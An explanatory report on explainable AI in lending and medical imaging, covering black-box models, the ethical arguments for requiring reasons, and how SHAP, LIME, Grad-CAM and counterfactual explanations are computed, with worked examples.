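# Explainable AI in medicine and finance, and the other routes to responsible use

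## What is a black-box model, and what counts as explaining it?

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and practices for making the outputs of artificial intelligence systems understandable to people. It is needed because some models are black boxes, which means people cannot follow how they turn inputs into outputs, either because the process is too complicated or because the model's owner keeps it secret. Banks and hospitals use black boxes in decisions where a mistake can make someone lose their home or harm their health.

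A bank refuses a loan because its credit-scoring model puts the applicant's risk of default above the bank's limit. A hospital's image-reading software flags a patient's chest scan as suspicious, and a radiologist has to decide whether to order more tests. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from a similar pair of cases and notes that the people affected want to know why the system gave its answer, whether the answer was fair, and what they could change to get a different one. The applicant can act on advice about what to change, for instance by paying off a credit card, but the patient mostly cannot and would rather know whether the shadow on the scan is real.

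### Four kinds of model

In this report, a model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases. Four kinds recur in medicine and finance, and they differ widely in how much of each a person can follow.

Logistic regression multiplies each input (income, debt, missed payments) by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A points scorecard does the same with small whole numbers as weights. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Four of its five yes-or-no items add a point each, and the fifth, being 40 or older, subtracts one. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests, neither of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for the arrests and one for being between 18 and 24. The table beside the scorecard lists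 the risk for a total of 2 as 73.1%, for 1 as 50% and for 0 as 26.9%. These percentages come from the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score)), so anyone with a calculator can check them. Doctors have devised hundreds of scores in this format by hand. A reader can see from the scorecard that being young adds a point, but not why youth is associated with a higher risk.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a number, and an ensemble combines the numbers from many trees. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud detector of 250 trees, each up to six questions deep, with 87 inputs that include location, the customer's device and the pace of recent payments. A person can read any single tree in a minute, but the score for one payment depends on all 250 trees and up to 1,500 questions. The same input can appear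 in dozens of trees with a different cut-off each time, so there is no one place to look up how location affected the score.

Deep neural networks are the usual choice for images. Numbers pass through layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a small non-linear step and passes the result on. In the scan case, the network's inputs are the brightness values of pixels. An engineer with access to the network can inspect every weight and repeat any piece of the arithmetic. But the weights in the middle layers don't correspond to anything a radiologist has a name for, whereas a point on a scorecard corresponds to something like "two or more prior arrests". In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper for financial regulators, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) conclude that nobody can definitively trace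 such a network's output to particular combinations of its inputs.

A large language model is a very large neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. GPT-3, an early example from OpenAI, has 175 billion weights. The software picks each token at random from the likelier candidates, so, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out, the same question can get different answers. Developers often disclose little about the training data. Unlike an image network, a language model produces text that a person can read, but that text is the output of a calculation that the person still can't follow.

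Lenders and hospitals accept less readable models mainly because they hope for better predictions. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which scores how well a model ranks cases by risk. Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.4 to two borrowers who defaulted, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three who repaid. Pairing each defaulter with each repayer makes six pairs. The model ranked the defaulter higher in five of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Halving every risk would change the probabilities but not the AUC, because the AUC depends only on their order.

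A model with a high AUC can also make many errors. The fraud detector has an AUC of 0.974. It handles about 4.2 million payments a day, of which about 0.08%, or roughly 3,400, are fraudulent. It catches 83% of those, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. It therefore flags about 1,100 honest payments every day, and the customers who made them may want to know why.

### Complexity and secrecy

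Rudin counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A model can meet one condition without the other. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts have used in bail and parole decisions, is based on more than 130 factors, and its owner does not publish the formula. But Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand the model if the company released it. Conversely, a language model with publicly downloadable weights has no secret formula, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still find its future behaviour hard to assess.

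Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A court order or a contract can end secrecy, but disclosure cannot make 175 billion weights readable. In finance, models are often both secret and too complex to understand, because firms buy them from outside suppliers. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite, found that for this reason half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used.

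A complex model can still be readable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of readability. A model is simulatable if a person can grasp all of it and work out its output for a given input, as with the five-item scorecard. It is decomposable if a person can examine each part separately. A generalised additive model, which learns one curve per input and adds the curves up, may take heavy computation to build, but a loan officer can still look at the curve for debt and see where risk starts to rise. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that even a linear model stops being simulatable when it has very many inputs, and stops being decomposable when engineers have heavily processed those inputs. So a model's family doesn't reliably show whether people can read it.

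Opacity also depends on who is looking, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) includes this in its definitions. The bank's scorecard is a black box to a refused applicant who never sees it, even if the bank's analysts know it by heart.

### Readable models and explanations after the fact

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an explanation broadly as evidence, support or reasoning about a system's output or process. An explanation that is wrong or that nobody understands still counts under this definition. Two separate principles are that the intended recipient should understand the explanation and that it should correctly reflect how the system produced its output. A fourth principle is that the system should operate only under the conditions it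 was designed for and when it has enough confidence in its answer.

One of two broad ways to supply an explanation is to use an interpretable model, which is simple or constrained enough that a person can follow its actual calculation, so the model is its own explanation. The constraint varies with the field. It may limit the number of inputs, or require that the predicted risk never fall as debt rises. For tables of data, a short model helps because a person can handle about seven items at once, according to psychological work cited by Rudin and by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

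The alternative is to keep the black box and use a separate method to explain its output afterwards, which is called a post-hoc explanation. For the refused loan, this might be a feature attribution such as SHAP, which divides responsibility for a score among the inputs, or a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the bank to approve the loan. For the scan, it is typically a saliency map, a heat map of the regions that supposedly influenced the output. Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should not rely on explained black boxes where a readable model will do.

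Either way, the explanation describes the model, not the applicant or the patient. If an attribution ranks an applicant's postcode highly, the postcode weighed heavily in the model's prediction, but that does not mean that living there makes people default. Similarly, a bright patch on a saliency map marks a part of the scan that influenced the model's output, and does not establish that disease is present there.

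An explanation can cover one decision (a local explanation) or the model as a whole (a global one), and the two can emphasise different factors. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes a credit model in which income carries half the weight overall but credit history decides a particular application. Suppose a scorecard awards up to 50 points for income, 30 for repayment history and 20 for time in the current job, with a pass mark of 60. A well-paid applicant with recent defaults gets 50, 0 and 8, and fails by two points. Income matters most in the scorecard overall, but that doesn't explain this rejection, because the applicant got full points for income. With a logistic regression or a scorecard, the same weights explain both the model and the decision, because anyone can plug in the applicant's figures. With a black box, a method that describes the model's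 general behaviour may reveal little about a single decision.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. The paper's example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written explanations to produce similar text. The text may sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the system reached its decision. Phillips and colleagues stress that faithfulness is also distinct from the accuracy of the decision. A letter that attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's short credit history is faithful if that history lowered the score, even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. It is unfaithful if the score depended on something else, even if the explanation sounds reasonable and the refusal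 was correct.

The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" have no agreed definitions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "interpretability" for how a model arrived at an output and "explainability" for why. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a framework for managing AI risk, reverses these definitions. Zhong finds that some writers treat readability as a precondition for explanation, some hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 practitioners considered the terms interchangeable. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge the inconsistency in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025) and make "explainability" the umbrella term. From here on, this report follows a similar usage, in which "explainable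 AI" covers both routes and "interpretable" applies only to a model whose actual calculation a person can follow.

### Who is asking

*Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, centers on the question "Explainable to whom?" and distinguishes six groups in finance alone. Five groups matter most across lending and medical imaging.

Developers want to find faults. Rudin recounts how Zech and colleagues noticed that their X-ray network was picking up on the word "portable" printed in the image, which describes the equipment rather than the patient's lungs. A developer needs an explanation detailed enough to expose such faults, and can handle technical output.

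The bank's validator did not build the model but has to judge whether it is sound. This is part of model risk management, which is how a bank tests, documents, approves and monitors its models. Validators need the model's theory, assumptions and known limits, and they care more about how it behaves across all borrowers than about how it treats any one of them. Regulators ask for much the same, along with evidence that the firm is not discriminating and a record of who is accountable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to customers, but in the payment-fraud case compliance officers and regulators also want to be able to reconstruct the reasoning behind any blocked payment.

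Doctors and loan officers have to decide whether to follow a model's output, often quickly. Sources disagree about how much detail helps them. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes clinicians inspecting how much each input contributed, while *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) describes someone with deep medical training but little knowledge of machine learning, who is responding to an urgent alert and needs to understand just enough to decide whether to intervene. Decision-makers also need to know what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this cannot adjust for it correctly. Similarly, a radiologist who knows the patient's history needs to know whether the software was given it too.

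Explanations may also be meant for the person the decision is about. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, despite its title, argues that applicants should get reasons. It objects that current tools produce output for developers, which people without a technical background find alien and cannot act on. For a layperson, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a counterfactual, for example that the bank would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. Patients need an accessible explanation that does not alarm them, according to *Who Are You Explaining To?*. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that designers who build the explanation around the clinician risk leaving the patient without one, dependent on whatever the clinician understood and chooses to pass on.

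## Why should a high-stakes decision come with reasons people can understand?

Applicants, patients, doctors and regulators all want explanations, but that alone doesn't show that anyone has to provide them, especially if doing so is expensive or makes the model less accurate. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five arguments that someone does. These arguments rest on different premises and require different information. Some require an account of the model's mechanism, meaning what it has learned to do with its inputs. Others require only the reasons for one decision, for instance that a lender rejected an application because of two missed payments. Still others require only that somebody can state and defend the rule, and that people can appeal.

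### Contesting an error

Institutions make mistakes, the person affected often knows facts that the institution lacks, and nobody can effectively challenge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues from these premises that people have a moral right to an explanation. One of the cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

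Vredenburgh argues that a right limits what decision-makers may do. It must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. A right to explanation protects "informed self-advocacy", which covers having a say in the rules, planning one's life to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account for misapplying them. This interest matters most in hierarchies that people can't realistically avoid, such as the courts, the welfare system and, for anyone who needs a mortgage, the banks.

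Vredenburgh thinks this interest requires decision-makers to give a high-level description of the rules, the reasons for them, and facts about what generally leads to a good outcome, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. They don't have to reconstruct how they reached a particular decision. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows why the general rule can be enough. It spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, earn nothing for the other half, and claim benefits only while out of work. The system would assume 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those with no income, and demand money back. Anyone who knew the method could show that the demand was wrong.

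A bare result is usually not enough. Several employers turned down Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled jobs that involved a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red". His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint, but most applicants have no lawyer in the family and wouldn't know what "red" measured or whether an employer should care. Vredenburgh therefore argues that the right to explanation should include free help from experts, similar to the help welfare caseworkers give when they tell a claimant which signature is missing.

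A refused applicant probably needs somewhat more than Vredenburgh's minimum. If the bank has recorded a stranger's default against them, knowing that defaults count heavily won't help until they learn that there is one on their record. So the applicant needs the main reasons for this refusal and a way to appeal, but doesn't need to know how the model works. Advice on how to get a different answer next time is a poor substitute. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, object that such advice takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects.

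Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that patients who distrust a diagnosis need a way to contest it, which may include a second opinion. They also argue that patients' reasons for doubt seldom concern how the software works internally. For the suspicious scan, the equivalent of an appeal is a reading by another radiologist or a further test.

*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. Vredenburgh concedes that some models are so complex that any simple statement of their rules would be somewhat inaccurate and might give people an illusion of understanding. What the right requires then depends on the stakes. It excludes an opaque procedure when the decision distributes serious harms or entitlements and people have no chance to understand how to meet the rules, but a rougher account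 may be enough when the decision distributes benefits. Vredenburgh takes US credit law, which requires reasons for every refusal, as a sign that the law treats credit as an entitlement.

### Catching an error

Doctors can ask a colleague why he or she recommends a treatment. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that doctors can rarely ask modern software the same thing. MYCIN, a program from the early 1970s that recommended antibiotics, could explain its recommendations by retracing its calculations. The argument assumes that models make mistakes a professional would recognise, but only after seeing what the output was based on.

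The standard example is a model, examined by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster, more intensive care. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home might have sent away patients who needed that care to survive. Doctors could recognize the problem once they saw the rule the model had learned.

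Selbst and Barocas think this example makes explanation look more powerful than it is, because every doctor already knows that asthma is bad for the lungs. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer, doctors could have read the rule just as easily but not known whether it was a quirk of the data or a discovery. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Explaining the model fixes only the first problem. To judge whether a rule makes sense, people rely on intuition, and they readily invent stories. For example, one employer's data showed that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. People can easily attribute this to initiative and find that convincing without checking whether it is the reason.

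This is a serious limit, because machine learning is appealing partly for finding patterns nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas propose asking "Why are these the rules?" and looking for the answer in records of what the developers set out to predict, the constraints they worked under, and the alternatives they rejected. A bank could keep such records even for a model that nobody can understand. They would show, for example, whether the bank was trying to predict default or profit, which an applicant could not learn from a list of influential inputs.

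Of the five arguments, this one comes closest to requiring an explanation of how the model works. Developers and validators need that explanation, because finding the asthma rule meant seeing what the pneumonia model had learned across all its patients. A radiologist reading one scan needs less, though it would help to know that the software had reacted to a rib and not to a nodule. Similarly, a loan officer could compare the reasons for a refusal with the applicant's file. In both cases the explanation has to be faithful to the model, or the professional will check the wrong thing. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and software more accurate, a claim that experiments can test.

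### Responsibility, consent and respect

Many people believe that a person can be responsible only for what they understand and control. If so, a doctor who follows a recommendation that nobody can explain isn't responsible for the result. Software can't be responsible either, so nobody is. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reject the idea that responsibility requires this understanding and control. Doctors use MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain, and they are still responsible for mistakes they make with them.

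The comparison is partly fair, but radiologists learn what kinds of false image a scanner produces and when to suspect one. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that physicians using AI should similarly be able, at least, to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. In the loan case, responsibility is easier to assign because the bank chose the model. According to a commentary on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, public agencies should explain decisions made with AI by the standard that already applies to human ones, because the agency remains fully responsible however it reached the decision. By the same reasoning, a bank would remain responsible if it had to defend its lending rule in ordinary language and give someone the authority to overturn a refusal, and it could do both without examining how the model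 works internally.

Consent matters mostly in medicine, since a loan applicant has little say in how the bank decides. A patient who agrees to a biopsy has to understand what they are agreeing to and why. Ploug and Holm list questions such a patient might reasonably ask, including how good the AI is, what alternatives the doctor considered and why the doctor followed the AI's advice. They trace these questions to uncertainty about the diagnosis, surprise at it, or suspicion that something has gone wrong, and each calls for a different answer. A surprised patient wants to know why the doctor diagnosed this disease rather than the one a neighbour with the same symptoms has. Current tools mostly show which features matter in the software's classification, but often can't show why it ruled out the alternatives.

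An explanation can also answer a question literally without telling people what they want to know. Ploug and Holm imagine a patient who asks why the hospital used a contrast agent in an ultrasound scan. An explanation of how the agent reflects sound would be correct, but the patient probably wanted to know which disease the doctor suspected and whether the agent has side effects. By this standard, consent to a biopsy depends far more on the software's error rates, the alternatives and the doctor's own reasoning than on a heat map.

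A patient may need to know what value judgements a recommendation contains. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes software that recommends a course of chemotherapy. The recommendation may embody a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, and neither doctor nor patient can tell. Durán and Jongsma attribute the problem to the lack of choice rather than the opacity, and suggest that the software should rank several treatments and give information on their risks. That helps if the developers can say what the ranking measures. But if the model learned to rank treatments from past doctors' choices, the developers may not know what trade-off the ranking reflects, and then consent does seem to require some knowledge of the mechanism. Even the suspicious scan involves such a judgement, because someone decided how many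 false alarms to accept for each cancer found.

The remaining argument applies even when the decision is correct. People can give and weigh reasons, and an institution that changes the course of someone's life without offering any treats that person as an item to be processed. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has this inherent value, but they find the value hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness, and it doesn't tell a bank what kind of explanation to send. They cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people can regard a proceeding as fair even when they lose, if they are treated with respect. A courteous but false letter might also leave people feeling fairly treated, so that feeling can't be the test. Respect requires the bank to give its true reasons for the refusal and to listen to the reply. The radiologist owes the patient the same honesty, which may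 mean admitting that nobody knows why the software flagged the scan.

### Medicine's unexplained treatments

Opponents of a general requirement for explanations point out that medicine has never met one. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials disproved it. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, and more of them developed cancer and died than in the comparison group.

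These cases support the general claim that a careful test is better evidence than an explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. On this view, hospitals should ask for proven accuracy on a clearly specified task, and preferring a readable but less accurate model will lead to deaths. Some authors call this preference a "lethal prejudice", though the charge applies only where the readable model is in fact less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) set out to answer the charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

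Opponents also read the asthma example differently. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care. The error would have been to use it to decide who needs that care, and testing it for that use could have exposed the problem. On this reading, a readable model even adds a danger, because a doctor may mistake an association for a cause and act on it.

The argument is strong against the claim that doctors must understand a mechanism before relying on it, but drugs and models differ in important ways. Véliz and colleagues note that the way aspirin works stays constant, whereas many models change as they take in new data, and that people decide how a model works. Even a model that doesn't change can go out of date. Their example is an algorithm that correctly diagnoses more serious cancers in a neighbourhood with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but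 the algorithm still uses the address as a risk factor, and some patients have unnecessary surgery.

Accuracy is harder to prove in lending, because a bank never observes whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The history of aspirin also has no bearing on the arguments from contestation and respect, because those arguments concern decisions to turn people down.

### Justified belief without transparency

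Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is justified in believing an output that nobody can explain if it comes from a process that produces trustworthy results most of the time. They call this theory computational reliabilism. For example, reasons to consider chemotherapy-dosing software reliable include checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether its results are an artefact of the model's assumptions, its record in earlier use, and the judgement of experts.

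They also argue that transparency alone isn't enough. A post-hoc explanation comes from a second program, and people need a reason to trust that program too. If it is also opaque, the original problem remains. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations that nobody has checked, but it has much less force against a scorecard, which needs no second program to explain it.

Under this theory, a reliable algorithm can also justify a belief without settling what to do about it. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that warns of a dangerous infection in premature babies. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may be justified in believing the warning, but it doesn't establish which course is right. Likewise, a reliable credit score may justify a bank in believing that one in five applicants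 with the same score will default. It doesn't establish whether refusing all five is fair, or whether the bank has the right person's records.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold software to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A radiologist may be unable to say what made a shadow look wrong. A loan officer may react to an applicant's accent and sincerely give income as the reason for the decision. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the reasoning in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent.

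Hill rejects the second premise, with good reason. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque and both need improvement, and they can also be opaque in different ways. An applicant can ask a loan officer a follow-up question or point out an overlooked fact. Different officers also make different mistakes, whereas one scoring model can repeat the same mistake for every applicant in the country. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, likewise defend a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations. Vredenburgh adds a practical reason to be at least as strict with software, since explanations are easier to get from it than from an organisation, though this holds only if the explanations are true.

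If AI were held to the same standard as people, much of the demand for reasons would remain. Institutions already expect people who make serious decisions to explain them. UK guidance on workplace discipline, for example, calls for clear rules and a record of why the employer acted. A refused borrower could still ask for the bank's reasons and appeal, and a patient could still question the doctor. Equal treatment would remove only the demand for the model's complete mechanism, since radiologists aren't expected to explain how their neurons produced a diagnosis.

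## How are explanations produced for a model nobody can read?

Anyone who can run a black-box model can learn a lot about it by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. SHAP and LIME work this way, and a search for counterfactuals can too. But the usual heat maps for medical scans use numbers from inside the network, so a hospital that can only send images to a supplier's software can't produce these maps itself.

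### Dividing a score among its inputs

SHAP explains a prediction by comparing it with an average. For example, a lender's model that uses only debt and income might put a refused applicant's risk of default at 0.50, against an average of 0.20 for a reference group of other borrowers. SHAP attributes part of the 0.30 difference to the applicant's debt and the rest to their income.

To do this, the software runs the model on mixed records, which take some inputs from the applicant and the rest from the reference group. With only the applicant's debt filled in, the risk is 0.35. With only the income, it is 0.25. So debt adds 0.15 if it goes in first (from 0.20 to 0.35) and 0.25 if it goes in after income (from 0.25 to 0.50). There is no reason to prefer either order, so the software assigns debt the average, 0.20. Income adds 0.05 if it goes in first and 0.15 if it goes in second, for an average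 of 0.10. The two shares add up to 0.30.

Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 as a way to share the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of other inputs that the software has already filled in, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's average output with only those filled in. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, and the second is what input i adds to the output at that point. The sum runs over every possible S, so an input's share is the average amount it adds to the output over every order of filling in the record. With two inputs, there are two possible sets S, and the fraction is 1/2 for each.

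In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP and showed that Shapley's rule is the only way to divide a prediction among its inputs that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get nothing. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. The proof takes as given v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of inputs, so whoever produces the explanation still has to choose it.

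That choice can change the answer. Say the lender compares the same applicant with a second group, whose debts are closer to the applicant's but whose incomes are much higher.

| Reference group | Nothing filled in | Debt only | Income only | Both | Debt's share | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

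Income is now the leading reason, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. Both answers are correct, because each explains why the applicant looks riskier than the group used for that comparison.

The lender also has to decide how to fill in the missing inputs. Lundberg and Lee's definition averages over people who share the applicant's known inputs. That average is hard to estimate, so many tools assume that the inputs are independent and draw the missing values from everybody. The model may then have to score records that no borrower could have, such as a card with a 5,000 dollar limit, an 8,000 dollar balance and 20% of the limit in use. Averaging over similar people avoids this, but postcode can then get a share even if the model uses income and ignores postcode, because knowing the postcode changes the income one would expect. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e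 Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they represent a missing input, so the SHAP values for a decision mean little unless the lender names the version used.

The other difficulty is the amount of computation. Each extra input doubles the number of combinations, so the fraud detector, with 87 inputs, would need about 1.5 × 10²⁶ of them to explain a single payment. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, runs the model on a sample of combinations and estimates the shares by regression. Tree SHAP uses the structure of decision trees to compute exact values. According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the time this takes grows with the number of trees times the leaves per tree times the square of the depth. For the fraud detector's 250 trees, with up to 64 leaves and six levels each, that product is 576,000, which a computer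 can handle easily. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the square of the depth to the depth itself. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the shares directly, which takes milliseconds per case. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, points out that the exact calculation is still impractical for a language model if every token counts as an input.

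### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, approximates the black box with a simple formula that is meant to hold only near the case being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrate it on a classifier that sorts online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The software makes thousands of copies of one post, each with random words deleted, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a weighted sum of only a handful of words to these outputs, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. Those words and their weights are the explanation.

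The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing. But for one post, LIME's list included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned to use the format of the messages, and nobody could have known this from its accuracy alone.

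For a loan, LIME estimates how the score responds to changes in each input near the applicant's current values. It assumes that the model behaves roughly like a straight line there, and that switching chosen parts of the input on and off can capture what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example where the second assumption fails. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no patch of the picture explains the label, because the tone is everywhere. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues reject LIME for explaining refusals because the first assumption may fail. A refused applicant may differ greatly from anyone the bank would accept, so a straight line that fits the model near the refused applicant may be badly wrong near an accepted one.

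Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of a case to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining an image network's prediction took about ten minutes. Because the copies are altered at random, two runs on the same case can rank the inputs differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this source of uncertainty.

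LIME and SHAP are more closely related than they look. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the copies get one particular set of weights, which Kernel SHAP uses. These weights are largest for copies that are nearly empty or nearly complete. With four inputs, a copy with one or three filled in counts twice as much as a copy with two. Under LIME's own weights, the contributions may not add up to the model's score.

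### Drawing a heat map over an X-ray

Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to pictures, by greying out patches instead of deleting words. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed a much faster method, *Grad-CAM*, for everyday photographs, and *Vispi* (2019) applies it to chest X-rays. The 121-layer network in *Vispi* scores each X-ray for several diseases. If a score is above 0.8, the software labels the X-ray with that disease and draws a heat map to show where it is.

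The map comes from one of the network's last layers, which holds a stack of small grids known as feature maps. Each grid records how strongly some pattern that the network has learned appears in each part of the image. For a given disease, the software works out how much the score would rise if each number in a grid rose slightly. It averages these sensitivities over the grid, which gives the grid a single weight. It then multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and replaces any negative total with zero. In symbols, the heat map is

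H = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ is the k-th grid and αₖ its weight. Finally, the software enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

In an invented example, two grids have four cells each. Reading row by row from the top left, the first grid contains 0, 2, 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.5. The second contains 3, 1, 0 and 0 and has a weight of −0.25. The weighted totals are −0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0.5, so the top right corner of the map is brightest and the bottom right is dimmer. The top left held the network's evidence against the disease, but it is blank because its total is negative. A radiologist looking at the map can't distinguish that corner from the bottom left, which had no effect.

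Grad-CAM shows which areas raised the score for one disease, but not what the network detected there. The method assumes that the late layer still preserves position and that one average weight fairly summarises a whole grid. The map is also coarser than it looks, because its smooth colours come from enlarging it. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell would be 2.5 centimetres wide on an X-ray 35 centimetres wide.

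An older method, class activation mapping, takes the grid weights directly from the network's final layer. *CheXNet* (2017), a pneumonia detector, produced its heat maps that way. The method works only if the grids feed straight into that layer. In a comparison on photographs by Selvaraju and colleagues, a network built this way had an error rate about three percentage points higher than a standard one. Grad-CAM works without this redesign and takes one run of the network and part of a backward pass, the calculation that training already uses to find sensitivities. Covering one patch at a time and rerunning the network gives similar maps but takes far more computation.

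### Searching for a different outcome

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. In its example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000.

To find such a statement, the software leaves the model alone and searches for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

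λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the model's output for the altered record, f(x′), is from the desired output, y′. The second measures the distance between the altered record and the real one, x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Measuring the distance requires a common scale for inputs as different as income and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by its typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation) and adding the results. This favours answers that change only a few inputs. But it measures how unusual a change is, not how hard it is to make. If the spread in a lender's data is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt, earning £15,000 more is a distance of 1.5 and paying off £4,000 is a distance of 2. When either change would secure the loan, the explanation will give the increase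 in income, though most people would find it easier to pay off the debt.

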